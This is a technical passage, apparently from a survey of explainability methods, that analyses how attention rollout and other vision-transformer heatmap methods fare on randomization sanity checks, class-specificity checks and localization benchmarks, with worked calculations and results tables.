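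### Structure that survives in the trained layers

Binder and colleagues object that cascading randomization leaves much of the trained model's structure in place. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* shows that channels with large activations are likely to still contribute strongly to the output after the layers above them are randomized. An accurate explanation of the partly randomized model should therefore resemble the explanation of the original model.

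A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and the layer above multiplies them by independent random weights from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The probability that the first channel still makes the larger contribution, ignoring its sign, is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(10)\approx 0.94 .$$

A test that expects the map to change completely would therefore penalize a method for correctly reporting that the first channel still matters most.

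This objection applies to rollout in a different form, because rollout's formula uses attention weights instead of activations. As the previous section showed, the trained layers below the randomized ones can keep the rollout map similar through much of the cascade. This is most likely when some of those layers have nearly uniform attention. Each such layer roughly halves the differences between the rows of the product of the trained layers' matrices. If those rows are identical, the map is the same whatever the attention in the layers above.

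The objection applies to the intermediate steps and to tests that leave some weights trained at the end. It does not apply to a map that stays the same once every weight is random, because no trained layers are left. For rollout, a cascade curve should therefore be compared with the map that the remaining trained layers would produce if the layers above them had uniform attention. The formula in the previous section gives this map.

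### Noise can get the best score

Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated maps score best on structural similarity, and they use this to argue against ranking explanation methods by their randomization scores. They also report that such rankings disagree with rankings from faithfulness tests.

In Angelakis's test on a vision transformer, RISE had the lowest top-10% overlap, 0.096, which is the best score on this measure, but its maps were probably mostly noise because this version used only 128 random masks. The maps had a rank correlation of only 0.011 with the effects of hiding single patches, compared with 0.001 for random scores. Plain rollout had the highest overlap but did much better than RISE on SaCo (0.304 versus 0.089), which measures whether patches with higher scores have larger effects on the output. Across the six methods, overlap and SaCo had a rank correlation of 0.54,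 so methods whose top patches changed less tended to do better on SaCo, although six methods are too few to establish a general relationship.

For the base-sized transformer, low similarity after randomization neither guaranteed nor ruled out a good ranking of the pixels. *Playing the Network Backward* measured how the model's output changed when the 20% of pixels that each map ranked highest were progressively removed, where a lower area under the curve is better. The plain gradient had the rank correlation closest to zero after randomization but the worst area, at 8.08. LRP with separate signs kept the most structure, yet its area of 6.97 was better than the 7.62 of gradient-weighted rollout. A version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions did well on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.027 and an area of 6.64.

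The reply to this objection is that the randomization test was meant to reject methods, not to rank those that pass. A method whose map never changes under randomization still fails, even if noisy maps score well. The objection is strongest against papers that treat a steeper drop in similarity as evidence of a better method.

### Dependence on the task and the model

In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the task can distort the results of randomization tests. If the object that determines the label is also the most prominent thing in the image, maps from a trained and a random model may both highlight it, for different reasons. Their similarity then partly reflects the choice of images. Using simple tasks they designed, Yona and Greenfeld showed that some of Adebayo and colleagues' conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks used in the earlier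 tests.

The argument applies to rollout because random attention can separate an object from a plain background when their patches look different. Photographs with one central object are therefore a poor choice for the test. A better design would train two models on the same images of two equally prominent objects, one to classify the left object and the other the right. If the models attend to different objects, their rollout maps should differ. If the maps are the same even though each model ignores the other's object, the models' use of the same evidence cannot explain the similarity. Since both models would be trained, the comparison would not depend on how attention behaves with random weights.

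In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, also from 2021, Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the checks on text classifiers and found that conclusions from images do not directly transfer to text. Like Gupta and Arora, they traced some of the similarity between maps to methods that multiply by the input.

*Playing the Network Backward* tested three networks, and its results varied considerably with the architecture. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a rank correlation of 0.180 on VGG-16 and −0.502 on ResNet-50. For LRP with separate signs, the values were 0.299 and 0.217 on these networks and 0.454 on the vision transformer. A method's pass or failure in a single test therefore applies only to the network and random weights tested. For the same reason, results from a two-layer model without a [CLS] token are limited evidence about rollout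 on a standard vision transformer.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* reports a randomization test on ten randomly chosen layers, using five explanation methods, none of them attention maps. Degradation, the measure of how much the maps changed, was generally high for two pretrained vision transformers. It was higher in the base-sized model than in the large one for four of the methods, and nearly the same in both for the fifth, integrated gradients.

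This does not show that explanations of the larger transformer depend less on its weights, because ten re-initialized layers are about half as large a share of its 24 transformer layers as of the base model's 12. The share of re-initialized layers cannot explain every result, though, since most methods showed more degradation in the deeper convolutional networks than in the shallower ones. The paper also found that pretraining typically made explanations depend more on the learned weights, so the same method can get different results on two networks with the same architecture.

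### Signs and absolute values

Comparing absolute values instead of raw scores does not affect the result for plain rollout, but it does for transformer maps that keep the sign of the evidence, such as CDAM and BiCAM. These methods multiply the attention weight by a class-dependent factor, much as gradient times input multiplies the input by the gradient. When the classifier head is random, the attention weight stays in the product while the class-dependent factor changes sign unpredictably.

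Suppose two patches have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the random head gives them independent, normally distributed factors with mean zero and equal variance. Ignoring signs, the first patch has the larger score with a probability of

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(9)\approx 0.93 .$$

If the signs are kept, either patch is equally likely to rank first. A tester who takes absolute values would conclude that the map had hardly changed, while one who keeps the signs would find that it had changed substantially. Both would be right about what they measured, because the map still shows where the attention is but no longer shows which patches count for the class.

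Gradient-weighted rollout also sets negative products to zero. In the same example, with a single attention head, the first patch ranks first with probability 0.48 and the second with probability 0.27. Both are zero in the remaining 25% of cases. Much of the change therefore comes from random signs that remove patches from the map. If 12 attention heads share the same attention weights but have independent factors, averaging over them almost always ranks the first patch first again. A gradient-weighted map can therefore resemble the original after a tester randomizes only the classification head, even though the map's formula depends on that head's weights.

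Taking the absolute value of the correlation itself, as the study of model size did, causes a different problem. The correlation between unrelated maps averages zero, but its absolute value averages more than zero. For two unrelated maps of 196 independent patch scores, the average absolute correlation is about 0.06, so the degradation, which is one minus the absolute correlation, would average 0.94. If neighbouring patches have such similar scores that each map has only about ten independent regions, the average absolute correlation rises to about 0.27 and the degradation falls to 0.73. A smooth map can therefore appear to depend less on the weights than a detailed one, even when both have changed completely.

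### Proposed repairs

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2024) proposed two changes to the test. One averages each map over several slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing the trained and randomized models. Averaging removes noise from both maps and leaves any structure they share, which reduces the advantage of noisy maps. This should help most with gradient-based maps. Plain rollout uses no gradients, so its result would probably change little, and any structure that random attention takes from the image would remain.

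Their other proposal is to randomize all the weights and use entropy to measure whether the map becomes more complex. They expect a map based on learned weights to be more orderly than one based on random weights. This method doesn't compare the two maps directly, so it doesn't require choosing a similarity score, but for attention maps the result depends on how one defines entropy.

One definition treats the patch scores as shares p_i that add up to one and computes

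$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

Entropy is highest for a flat map, at log n for n patches, or 5.28 for 196. A nearly flat map with relative spread v has an entropy about v²/2 lower. If random weights make attention almost uniform, the entropy of the rollout map rises for any trained map that is not flat, so rollout is almost certain to pass, even if the trained map highlighted the wrong patches.

Another definition computes the entropy of a histogram of the patch scores. All the scores in a flat map fall into one bin, so its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. The same change from a trained map to a flat one now lowers complexity, so rollout fails. Rescaling the map to a fixed range before binning could reverse the result again, because it would spread tiny differences across many bins.

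Using entropy instead of similarity avoids the problem with cosine, but the result still depends on how the tester draws the random weights. Kaiming initialization can make attention quite uneven, so the entropy of the shares could fall even though the map depends entirely on the weights.

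## Segmentation and pointing tests

Localization tests compare a heatmap with a box or mask that a person drew around the labelled object, so they measure plausibility. If each test image contains one main object, a map that is the same for every class can score well. When an image contains several classes, such a map's score has a strict upper limit.

### How the scores work

The tester first enlarges the map to the size of the image. Let G be the set of pixels inside the object's mask and m_i the map's score at pixel i. Two of the scores also need a threshold, such as the map's mean, and M is the set of pixels above it. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that lie in both sets or in neither. Intersection over union (IoU) is

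$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|} ,$$

which is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this ratio over the labels, which are "object" and "background" when each image has one mask.

Average precision needs no threshold. The pixels are ranked from highest to lowest score, and each object pixel gets a value, which is the share of pixels up to and including it that belong to the object. Average precision is the mean of these values, and it is 1 if every object pixel outranks every background pixel. Mean average precision (mAP) then averages this over labels or images.

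The pointing game uses only the map's maximum and counts a hit if it falls on the object. Some versions also accept a maximum slightly outside the object. A common tolerance is 15 pixels, almost the width of one patch in a base-sized vision transformer. Attribution localization is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{AL}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G} m_i}{\sum_i m_i} .$$

The grid pointing game needs no drawn masks. The tester joins images of different classes into a mosaic, such as a 2 × 2 grid, and computes a map of the whole mosaic for each class. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the cell showing that class.

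A ten-patch example shows how these scores can disagree. The object occupies the first four patches. Map A gives each object patch 4 and each background patch 1. Map B gives the object patches 10, 2, 2 and 2, and each background patch 1. Map C adds 10 to every value in map A. The thresholded scores use each map's mean as the threshold.

| Score | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit |
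| Average precision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution localization | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Pixel accuracy | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| IoU for the object | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

All three maps rank every object patch above every background patch. Map B scores lower on the thresholded metrics because its one bright patch raises the mean to 2.2, above the values of the other three object patches. Map C scores lower on attribution localization because most of its total is an uninformative constant. A flat map would score 0.4 on attribution localization, which is the object's share of the image.

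Subtracting the minimum from each map, as display software often does, would raise the attribution localization of both A and C to 1. This matters for rollout because nearly uniform attention in some layers adds a similar amount to every patch. A low attribution localization can therefore mean that rollout ranks the patches badly, or only that the map's minimum value is high.

### Results on images with one main object

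A comparison by Chefer and colleagues, now several years old, did the most to present rollout as a reasonable baseline for localization. They used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 categories with object masks. They enlarged the 14 × 14 maps with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring patches, and thresholded each map at its mean to compute pixel accuracy. All values are percentages.

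| Method | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention map | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Class-agnostic rollout beats class-specific Grad-CAM by 9 to 15 points on every metric. Partial LRP, which is class-agnostic in practice, also beats Grad-CAM by a wide margin.

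Each image in this test has one mask, and the task is to separate the main object from its surroundings. The ability to produce a different map for another class therefore doesn't improve a method's score. A classifier trained on such pictures is likely to attend to the main object, so a map of its attention can cover the object without any information about the logits.

Scoring against the mask also favors maps that cover the whole object. Suppose a dog fills 40 patches, and the model distinguishes its breed from others using ten of them, around the head. An attention map that marks all 40 patches has an IoU of 1 for the object. A class-specific map that marks only the ten has an IoU of 0.25, even if it more accurately shows why the model chose this breed. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a map should contain all of the object's pixels or only the few places that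 lead the model to choose its label.

Neither class specificity nor using only the last layer explains Grad-CAM's low scores. Chefer and colleagues' method is also class-specific, and it ranks first. When restricted to the last layer, it still reached 78.32% pixel accuracy and 59.93% mIoU. Multiplying across all layers, the step it shares with rollout, added only 1.4 points of accuracy and 2.0 points of mIoU. Using only a layer near the input gave much lower scores of 60.30% and 39.06%.

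Pixel accuracy is hard to interpret without a chance level. Marking a random half of the pixels gives an expected accuracy of 50% whatever the object's size, and plain LRP scores barely above that. If the object covers 30% of the image, a map that marks only a single very bright patch in the background agrees with the mask on about 70% of the pixels, which is higher than the averages for Grad-CAM and the raw attention map. The object's IoU for this map is zero, which makes the failure clear.

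### What a class-agnostic map can score with several classes

Suppose an image shows K objects of different classes whose masks do not overlap, and a tester scores the same map against each mask. The map's single maximum pixel can lie in at most one mask, so the map gets at most one hit in K attempts at the pointing game. The shares of the map's total inside the masks add up to at most 1, so its attribution localization averages at most 1/K.

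The same limit holds for IoU. The union of M and any mask is at least as large as M itself, which gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|M\cap G_k|}{|M\cup G_k|}\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|M\cap G_k|}{|M|}\;\le\;1 .$$

If an image contains a dog that fills 60 patches and a cat that fills 50, a single map that marks both animals exactly has an IoU of 60/110 = 0.55 for the dog and 50/110 = 0.45 for the cat. A map that marks only the dog scores 1 for the dog and 0 for the cat. Both maps average 0.5 across the two animals. A class-specific method could score 1 for both because it produces a separate map for each.

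Pixel accuracy shows little of this difference. In a grid of 196 patches, the map that marks both animals agrees with the dog's mask on 146 patches (74%) and with the cat's mask on 136 (69%). Someone who saw only these percentages might think the map separated the two animals fairly well.

In the grid pointing game, the upper limit becomes an exact value. The cells of a 2 × 2 mosaic cover the whole image, so the four shares of a non-negative map add up to 1. If the map is the same for all four classes, its mean score is exactly 0.25. Rollout from a trained model, rollout from a random model and a flat map all get this mean, so the test cannot rank class-agnostic maps. A mean well above 0.25 requires maps that shift towards the right cell when the class changes, so the test also checks class specificity.

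That result holds only if the tester scores all four classes. Suppose the [CLS] token's attention is split among the classes in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the tester scores only the predicted class, rollout may get 0.4, because the model often predicts the class it attends to most.

A mosaic of four 224 × 224 images is 448 × 448 pixels, which gives a vision transformer 784 patches instead of 196. The tester has to either stretch the position embeddings over the larger grid or shrink each image to 112 × 112 pixels, which leaves only 49 patches per class. Either change can affect how well the model recognizes the four classes, so it makes sense to use only mosaics in which the model still gives each of them a high logit compared with absent classes.

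*LeGrad* (2025) shows that a method can score well on most tests without separating classes at all. It ran the tests from *FunnyBirds*, which use computer-generated birds with known parts, on a base-sized vision transformer. Rollout scored between 0.76 and 0.86 on the five tests that do not compare target classes, but 0 on target sensitivity. Grad-CAM scored 0.48 on target sensitivity, about what two unrelated maps would get. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.95, and *LeGrad*'s own method scored 0.97.

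### Rollout in a newer comparison

*Playing the Network Backward* also compared its vision transformer's heatmaps with pixel masks. It used scenes from Pascal VOC 2012 and the 565 ImageNet images from its randomization test, which belong to ImageNet-S, a collection with masks. It lists attention rollout as "AR", which confirms what that label means in its randomization results.

The VOC evaluation used one test case for each class in an image, with that class's mask and the nearest ImageNet class as the target. It excluded people, who have no suitable ImageNet class, and objects covering fewer than 64 pixels. The table gives attribution localization (AL) and the pointing game (PG) hit rate.

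| Method | AL, ImageNet-S | PG, ImageNet-S | AL, VOC | PG, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.272 | 0.471 |
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 0.295 | 0.360 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.533 | 0.743 | 0.355 | 0.712 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.615 | 0.878 | 0.413 | 0.729 |
| LRP with extra weight on positive contributions | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.403 | 0.591 |
| The paper's own method | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.459 | 0.562 |

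Rollout does poorly even on ImageNet-S, where each test case has one target class. The maximum of its map falls on the object in 56.5% of images, and adding gradients raises this to 74.3%. These results do not contradict the older comparison, because they include no Grad-CAM result for the vision transformer, and most of the stronger methods they cover are missing from the older table.

On VOC, rollout's attribution localization is lower than the plain gradient's. The upper limit for class-agnostic maps explains little of this gap. The VOC test has 2,743 cases from 2,293 images, or about 1.2 classes per image. If the maximum pixel in each image always hit a labelled object, rollout would get 2,293 hits in 2,743 attempts, a rate of 0.84. Its actual rate is 0.471, so the maximum often lands on none of the labelled objects. Some of these maxima may lie on people, who appear in the images but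 have no test cases.

The rollout in this table also differs from the standard formula. *Playing the Network Backward* tried residual weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a separate set of 50 images and kept 0.75, the highest, for both datasets. If each layer's matrix is 0.25A + 0.75I, a path from the [CLS] token to the input includes an average of three attention steps in 12 layers, compared with six under the usual equal weights. Paths with exactly one attention step carry about 13% of the total instead of 0.3%. Rollout therefore did best at the weight that mixed tokens least, and an even higher weight might have done better.

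For the vision transformer, the paper searched 672 combinations of settings for its own method and four for rollout. A larger search gives more chances to fit the localization scores. The VOC result reduces this concern, because the paper kept its own method's ImageNet-S settings but retuned the other methods on VOC images. Its method still had the highest attribution localization on VOC, though several others, including both gradient-based methods related to rollout, scored higher in the pointing game.

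### Ties, sharpness and resolution

In a patch-based map, many pixels can tie for the highest score. *Playing the Network Backward* enlarged such maps by giving all 256 pixels of a patch the same score, and its pointing game counted a hit if any of the top-scoring pixels lay on the object. The highest-scoring patch therefore counted as fully correct even if only one corner overlapped the object. This rule favors LIME and KernelSHAP even more, because they assign one score to a whole image segment, and their highest-scoring segments had a median size of more than 1,000 pixels.

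The paper checked the effect on ImageNet-S in two ways. One check scored a single pixel drawn at random from the maximum region. The other averaged every map over the same 16 × 16 pixel cells before running the pointing game.

| Method | Any maximum pixel | One random maximum pixel | After averaging over cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.565 | 0.516 | 0.565 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.743 |
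| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |
| LRP with extra weight on positive contributions | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |

With one random pixel, rollout's score falls to 0.516, almost level with integrated gradients at 0.513. The ratio of the two rollout scores shows that, when rollout hit the object, an average of 9% of its brightest patch lay outside the mask. For LIME, the figure is 23%. The version of LRP that gives positive contributions extra weight replaces KernelSHAP in first place.

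Averaging over cells doesn't change the results for rollout, because the cells coincide with its patches. It helps pixel-level maps by removing isolated bright spots. SmoothGrad, for example, goes from scoring below gradient-weighted rollout to scoring well above it. No resolution is neutral between the two kinds of map, so a comparison between them should report results at more than one.

Whether ties occur also depends on how the tester enlarges the map. Bilinear interpolation, which Chefer and colleagues used, usually produces a single highest pixel near the middle of the brightest patch, or on the image's edge if that patch is at the border. The same rollout scores can therefore give a hit with one enlargement method and a miss with another.

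Patches also limit how well a map can match an outline. Suppose an object is a square of 112 × 112 pixels, shifted by half a patch both horizontally and vertically from the patch grid. It covers 36 patches fully, 24 by half and four by a quarter. Marking all but those four gives the best IoU, which is only 0.79. A map with one score per patch can exceed this only if interpolation happens to smooth its edges in the right way. The same limit applies to rollout and to class-specific methods that work on patches, but not to pixel-based methods.

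Attribution localization favours sharp maps. The method in *Playing the Network Backward* has a temperature parameter that controls how narrowly it concentrates the scores. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised attribution localization from 0.461 to 0.723. The pointing game score rose to 0.830 at a temperature of 0.5, then fell to 0.816 at 0.3. Part of the gain in attribution localization therefore came from concentrating the map rather than from finding the object more often.

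Squaring the scores of any map can have a similar effect. If an object covers 30% of the image and its patches score twice as high as the background, attribution localization is 0.46. Squaring the scores makes the ratio four to one and raises attribution localization to 0.63 without changing how the patches are ranked. Rollout's 0.447 on ImageNet-S might rise in the same way, so a gap in attribution localization alone does not show that another method found better patches.

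### The centre of the image

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture. A map with a fixed bright spot at the centre can therefore score well on a localization test, though it uses neither the image nor the model. This map is the same for every class and every set of weights, so it fails both the class specificity and randomization checks.

To calculate how well a fixed map can perform, suppose the object is an 8 × 8 square of patches in the 14 × 14 grid and the map marks a square of the same size at the centre. The columns give the object's distance from the centre.

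| Score for the fixed map | One patch right, one down | Two patches right, two down |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 85% | 71% |
| IoU for the object | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Pointing game, maximum at the centre | hit | hit |

Real objects have irregular outlines and vary in size, so these numbers do not predict what the fixed map would score on a real dataset. They do show that a map can reach a pixel accuracy of around 70% without using any information from the model. The tables in Chefer and colleagues' paper and in *Playing the Network Backward* do not include a centre map, so it is hard to tell how much of rollout's score reflects where objects usually appear.

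Image preprocessing can strengthen the centre bias. *Playing the Network Backward* cropped each VOC image to its central square and excluded the 105 test cases whose object lay entirely outside the crop, because the scores are undefined without a mask. A centre map would have failed in all of these cases.

A tester can estimate a method's positional bias by pairing each image's mask with the heatmap of a different image. If the shuffled pairs score nearly as well as the correct ones, the method mostly highlights the same part of the frame regardless of the image. The grid pointing game reduces the effect of centre bias because the four cells of its 2 × 2 mosaic meet at the centre, so highlighting that point favours none of them.

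### Background patches that attract attention

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens in plain background regions receive very high attention. *LeGrad* found that raw attention maps tend to highlight a few isolated spots, often in the background, and that methods built on raw attention highlight the same spots. A highlighted patch of sky then looks like evidence for the class. That single patch can determine the pointing game result and push the rest of the map below a fixed threshold.

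*LeGrad* describes tokens that receive high attention as registers, which the model uses to stabilize its internal computation rather than as evidence about the image. On this account, changing the attention to such a token barely affects the logit, so the gradient is close to zero even though the attention is high. *LeGrad*'s method leaves the attention weights out of the final product. It averages the positive gradients over all layers, computing each layer's gradients from a class score for that layer's tokens.

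The effect on rollout depends on the layer where the high attention begins. Suppose every token gives 30% of its attention to one background patch and spreads the rest evenly over the other 196 tokens. In the raw attention map, the background patch scores 84 times as high as any other. If this happens in all 12 layers, rollout gives the same ratio. If it happens only in the top six, while attention in the lower six is uniform, the ratio in the rollout map falls to 1.9. By the time the upper layers attend to the background token, it already contains information from the whole image, so rollout spreads that token's weight across all the patches.

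Rollout can therefore make these spots much weaker, but the background patch still ranks first in this example, so the result is a miss in the pointing game either way. Rescaling the map for display also makes the patch the brightest point again.

Researchers have proposed training the transformer with a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch. These give the model somewhere else to store such information. The heatmap leaves out their entries, as it does the [CLS] token's own entry, so high attention to them does not appear as a bright spot. In the last example, replacing the background patch with a register would leave a flat map. Registers do not make rollout class-specific, and they cannot fix the heatmap of a model trained without them.

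*LeGrad* also tested SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, on locating the region that fits a text label in OpenImagesV7 images. The localization score is a variant of mIoU, in percent. The removal columns give accuracy in the ImageNet perturbation test, using maps for the predicted class. A good map scores high in the first removal column and low in the second.

| Method | Localization | Least important removed first | Most important removed first |
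|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.07 | 47.81 | 25.74 |
| Raw attention map | 0.09 | 44.42 | 25.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.97 | 41.25 | 35.10 |
| A later method based on Chefer and colleagues' work | 1.94 | 47.12 | 22.35 |
| *LeGrad*'s own method | 25.40 | 50.08 | 18.48 |

Rollout beats Grad-CAM in both removal tests, but its localization score is about a hundredth of Grad-CAM's. Lack of class information can't fully explain the low score. A map that marks the entire image has no class information either, but its IoU equals the object's share of the image. To score close to zero, a map has to miss the objects almost completely.

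Isolated background spots could cause this. If the tester rescales each map to between 0 and 1 and marks everything above a fixed value, a dominant background patch may be the only one marked. *LeGrad* found that SigLIP produced high scores in background regions with every heatmap method, seemingly regardless of the image. To correct this, it computed a second map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and set the first map to zero wherever the second exceeded 0.8.

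The correction suits class-specific maps, because spots that appear for every text are unlikely to be evidence for a particular one. But rollout produces the same map for "a photo of" as for "leopard", so the correction would erase that map's highest values, including any on the leopard. If *LeGrad* used the correction for all methods, it would lower rollout's score for a reason unrelated to where the model's attention went.

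SigLIP also has no [CLS] token. It combines the patch tokens through a final attention step with a learned query, so the row that rollout normally turns into a heatmap does not exist. *LeGrad* adapted several methods to this final step, but not rollout. The score of 0.07 is therefore poor evidence of how well rollout works on a standard vision transformer, and the VOC results give a more useful estimate.

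Class-specific methods use the target in their formulas, which makes good localization possible in scenes with several objects but does not guarantee it. On this task, Grad-CAM scored only 8.72 on a standard base-sized vision transformer trained to match images with text, while LeGrad scored 48.38.

### Localization and model size

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* tested whether larger models, which usually classify better, also produce heatmaps that match objects better. It compared 11 models, including a base-sized and a large vision transformer, on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. It used the same five heatmap methods as in its randomization test, which do not include rollout. In 90 comparisons between models of different sizes, the largest model did best in 11, smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and 48 showed no significant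 difference. Most effects were negligible or small.

One of the study's two scores is relevance rank accuracy. For a mask of K pixels, this is the fraction of the map's K highest-valued pixels that fall inside the mask. A random ranking would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the mask covers, which gives a chance level for each dataset. The table compares this chance level with the lowest and highest average scores among the five methods.

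| Dataset | Chance level | Base-sized transformer | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195–0.302 | 0.203–0.290 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.313–0.350 | 0.315–0.328 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009–0.026 | 0.016–0.023 |

On the pet photographs, both transformers classified almost perfectly, but no method's maps were much better than a random ranking. When all the scores are this close to chance, there is little room for model size to affect them, so the 48 non-significant results are weaker evidence that size makes no difference than they seem. The overall finding does not rest only on scores near chance, because some convolutional networks scored higher. A pretrained ResNet-50, for example, reached 0.458 on the pets using Grad-CAM.

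The study's other score, dual-polarity precision, is the average of the share of positive values inside the mask and the share of negative values outside it. A map without negative values gets zero for the second share, so its score cannot exceed 0.5. A random map of this kind has an expected score of half the mask's share of the image, or 0.149 for the pets, because part of its total still falls inside the mask. Grad-CAM's scores of 0.155 and 0.158 on the two transformers are therefore close to chance, although the study gives the chance level for such maps as 0 and concludes that the scores are clearly above it. Rollout would have the same maximum and the same chance level as Grad-CAM.

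The choice of layer may explain why Grad-CAM did so badly on the transformers. The study applied it to a normalization step in the last layer, after tokens exchange information for the last time. If the classifier uses only the [CLS] token, the patch tokens at that step can no longer affect any logit. Chefer and colleagues had avoided the model's final output because the gradient there is zero for every token except [CLS]. At the normalization step, Grad-CAM can use the [CLS] token's gradient to weight the features, but it displays them at patch tokens that the classifier doesn't use.

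## What passing or failing says about faithfulness

Whether a failed check matters depends on what someone uses the heatmap to claim, because each check tests a premise that only some claims rely on. If the premise is false, those claims lose their support. The checks test necessary conditions for faithfulness, but passing both is not sufficient, because a claim may still be false for another reason.

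### What a failure rules out

A map can be evidence of why the model chose "dog" over "cat" only if it would have looked different had the reason been different. In the dog-and-cat model, swapping the classifier head's weights for the two classes makes the model predict "cat" based on the dog patch. Rollout gives (0.6, 0.4) both before and after the swap, so it is not evidence of why the model chose one class over the other.

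If a map fails the class-specificity check even though the evidence for the two classes differs, it can't be used to explain why the model favors one class over the other. The bright patches may still be the ones that reach the [CLS] token, since all classes share that token, but other tests are needed to establish this.

The randomization test checks whether a map reflects what the model learned. A map that fails could still mark the patches the model used, since even an edge detector may happen to mark the right pixels, but the map is not evidence that the model used those patches.

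### When an unchanged map is correct

If a map is meant only to show the model's attention, it should stay the same when the classifier head is randomized, because the head does not affect attention. Rollout's similarity of 1 at this step is therefore correct for a map of attention, but it rules out rollout as an explanation of the evidence for a class.

The same can happen when all the weights are random. If random attention separates the sky from the grass much as trained attention did, accurate maps of the two models will look alike. An accurate method can therefore fail the test because the models are similar.

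A better test of such a caption is to change the attention and see whether the map changes too. Rollout maps reflect only some of these changes, because rollout averages the heads. For example, two heads that give a pair of patches weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same average as two heads that both give (0.5, 0.5), so rollout cannot distinguish these cases.

### A map that passes both checks and explains nothing

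A short program can pass both checks with random noise. It feeds the model's weights and the name of the target class into a hash function, which turns data into a number and gives an unrelated number if the data change even slightly. The program then seeds a random number generator with this number and draws 196 patch scores.

A program could generate a random map from a seed computed from the model's weights and the class, without using the image. The same model and class would always give the same map. The maps for "dog" and "cat" would be unrelated, with a correlation close to zero, and changing a single weight would also produce an unrelated map. If testers judged the class specificity and randomization checks by similarity alone, the program would get a nearly perfect result on both.

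The seeded noise would fail a class-specificity check that also measures where the maps differ, scoring about 0.5 on target sensitivity. A more elaborate program can pass even that check by using a separate object detector. It shows the detector's outline of the target class whenever the classifier ranks that class among its top five, and the seeded noise otherwise.

On a picture of a dog and a cat, this map correctly moves from one animal to the other when the target class changes. Randomizing the classifier's weights nearly always turns the map into noise, because a given class then reaches the top five of 1,000 only about 0.5% of the time. The map would also do well on localization tests. Yet it would highlight the hull for the classifier that recognizes boats by the water around them. To expose the error, a tester has to remove the hull and the water separately and see which removal lowers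 the "boat" logit.

### Whether it helps to use the model's own computation

The object detector fails because it is unrelated to how the classifier works. Rollout uses the attention weights that the model computes in producing its output, so one might trust it more. Jia and colleagues tested a version of this idea, the native-readout hypothesis, which predicts that a heatmap method will be more faithful the closer it is to the operations the model uses to reach its decision. They class rollout as close and Grad-CAM as more distant, because Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients.

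They trained four networks three times each on wafer images of 64 × 64 pixels and tested 198 images per run. Two networks were convolutional. The third was Swin, a transformer that keeps its features in a spatial grid and has no [CLS] token, and the fourth was a small vision transformer with 4 × 4 pixel patches. Rollout on the vision transformer had the lowest area under the removal curve overall and in eight of the nine classes.

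That comparison changes both the model and the method, so results for different rankings on the same vision transformer are more informative. Lower values are better.

| Ranking | Area under the removal curve |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Rollout | 0.211 |
| Raw attention map, last layer | 0.367 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

The values for rollout and raw attention are averages over three training runs. The other values come from a single run, in which rollout scored 0.221. Rollout clearly found pixels that mattered on these images. It still scored 0.216 on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly, so its advantage over the other networks does not come from the transformer being a weaker classifier.

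Jia and colleagues attribute 0.125 of rollout's advantage to using attention directly (0.492 − 0.367) and 0.156 to combining all the layers (0.367 − 0.211). The first figure is doubtful because they applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, where the patch tokens may no longer affect any logit. Resolution is another problem, since Grad-CAM on Swin divided the whole wafer into 2 × 2 cells, while rollout scored 256 patches. Gradient-weighted rollout would have been a fairer comparison because it uses the same attention matrices as rollout at the same resolution.

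RISE did best on the wafers without using anything inside the model, so a good ranking does not require staying close to the model's computation. Results on the study's second dataset, MVTec AD, which contains photographs of industrial products with masks of their defects, suggest that staying close is not enough either. On that dataset, where lower scores are better, rollout scored 0.770, the worst result among the four networks' usual methods. Grad-CAM on a convolutional network scored 0.413, and RISE on the vision transformer scored 0.656.

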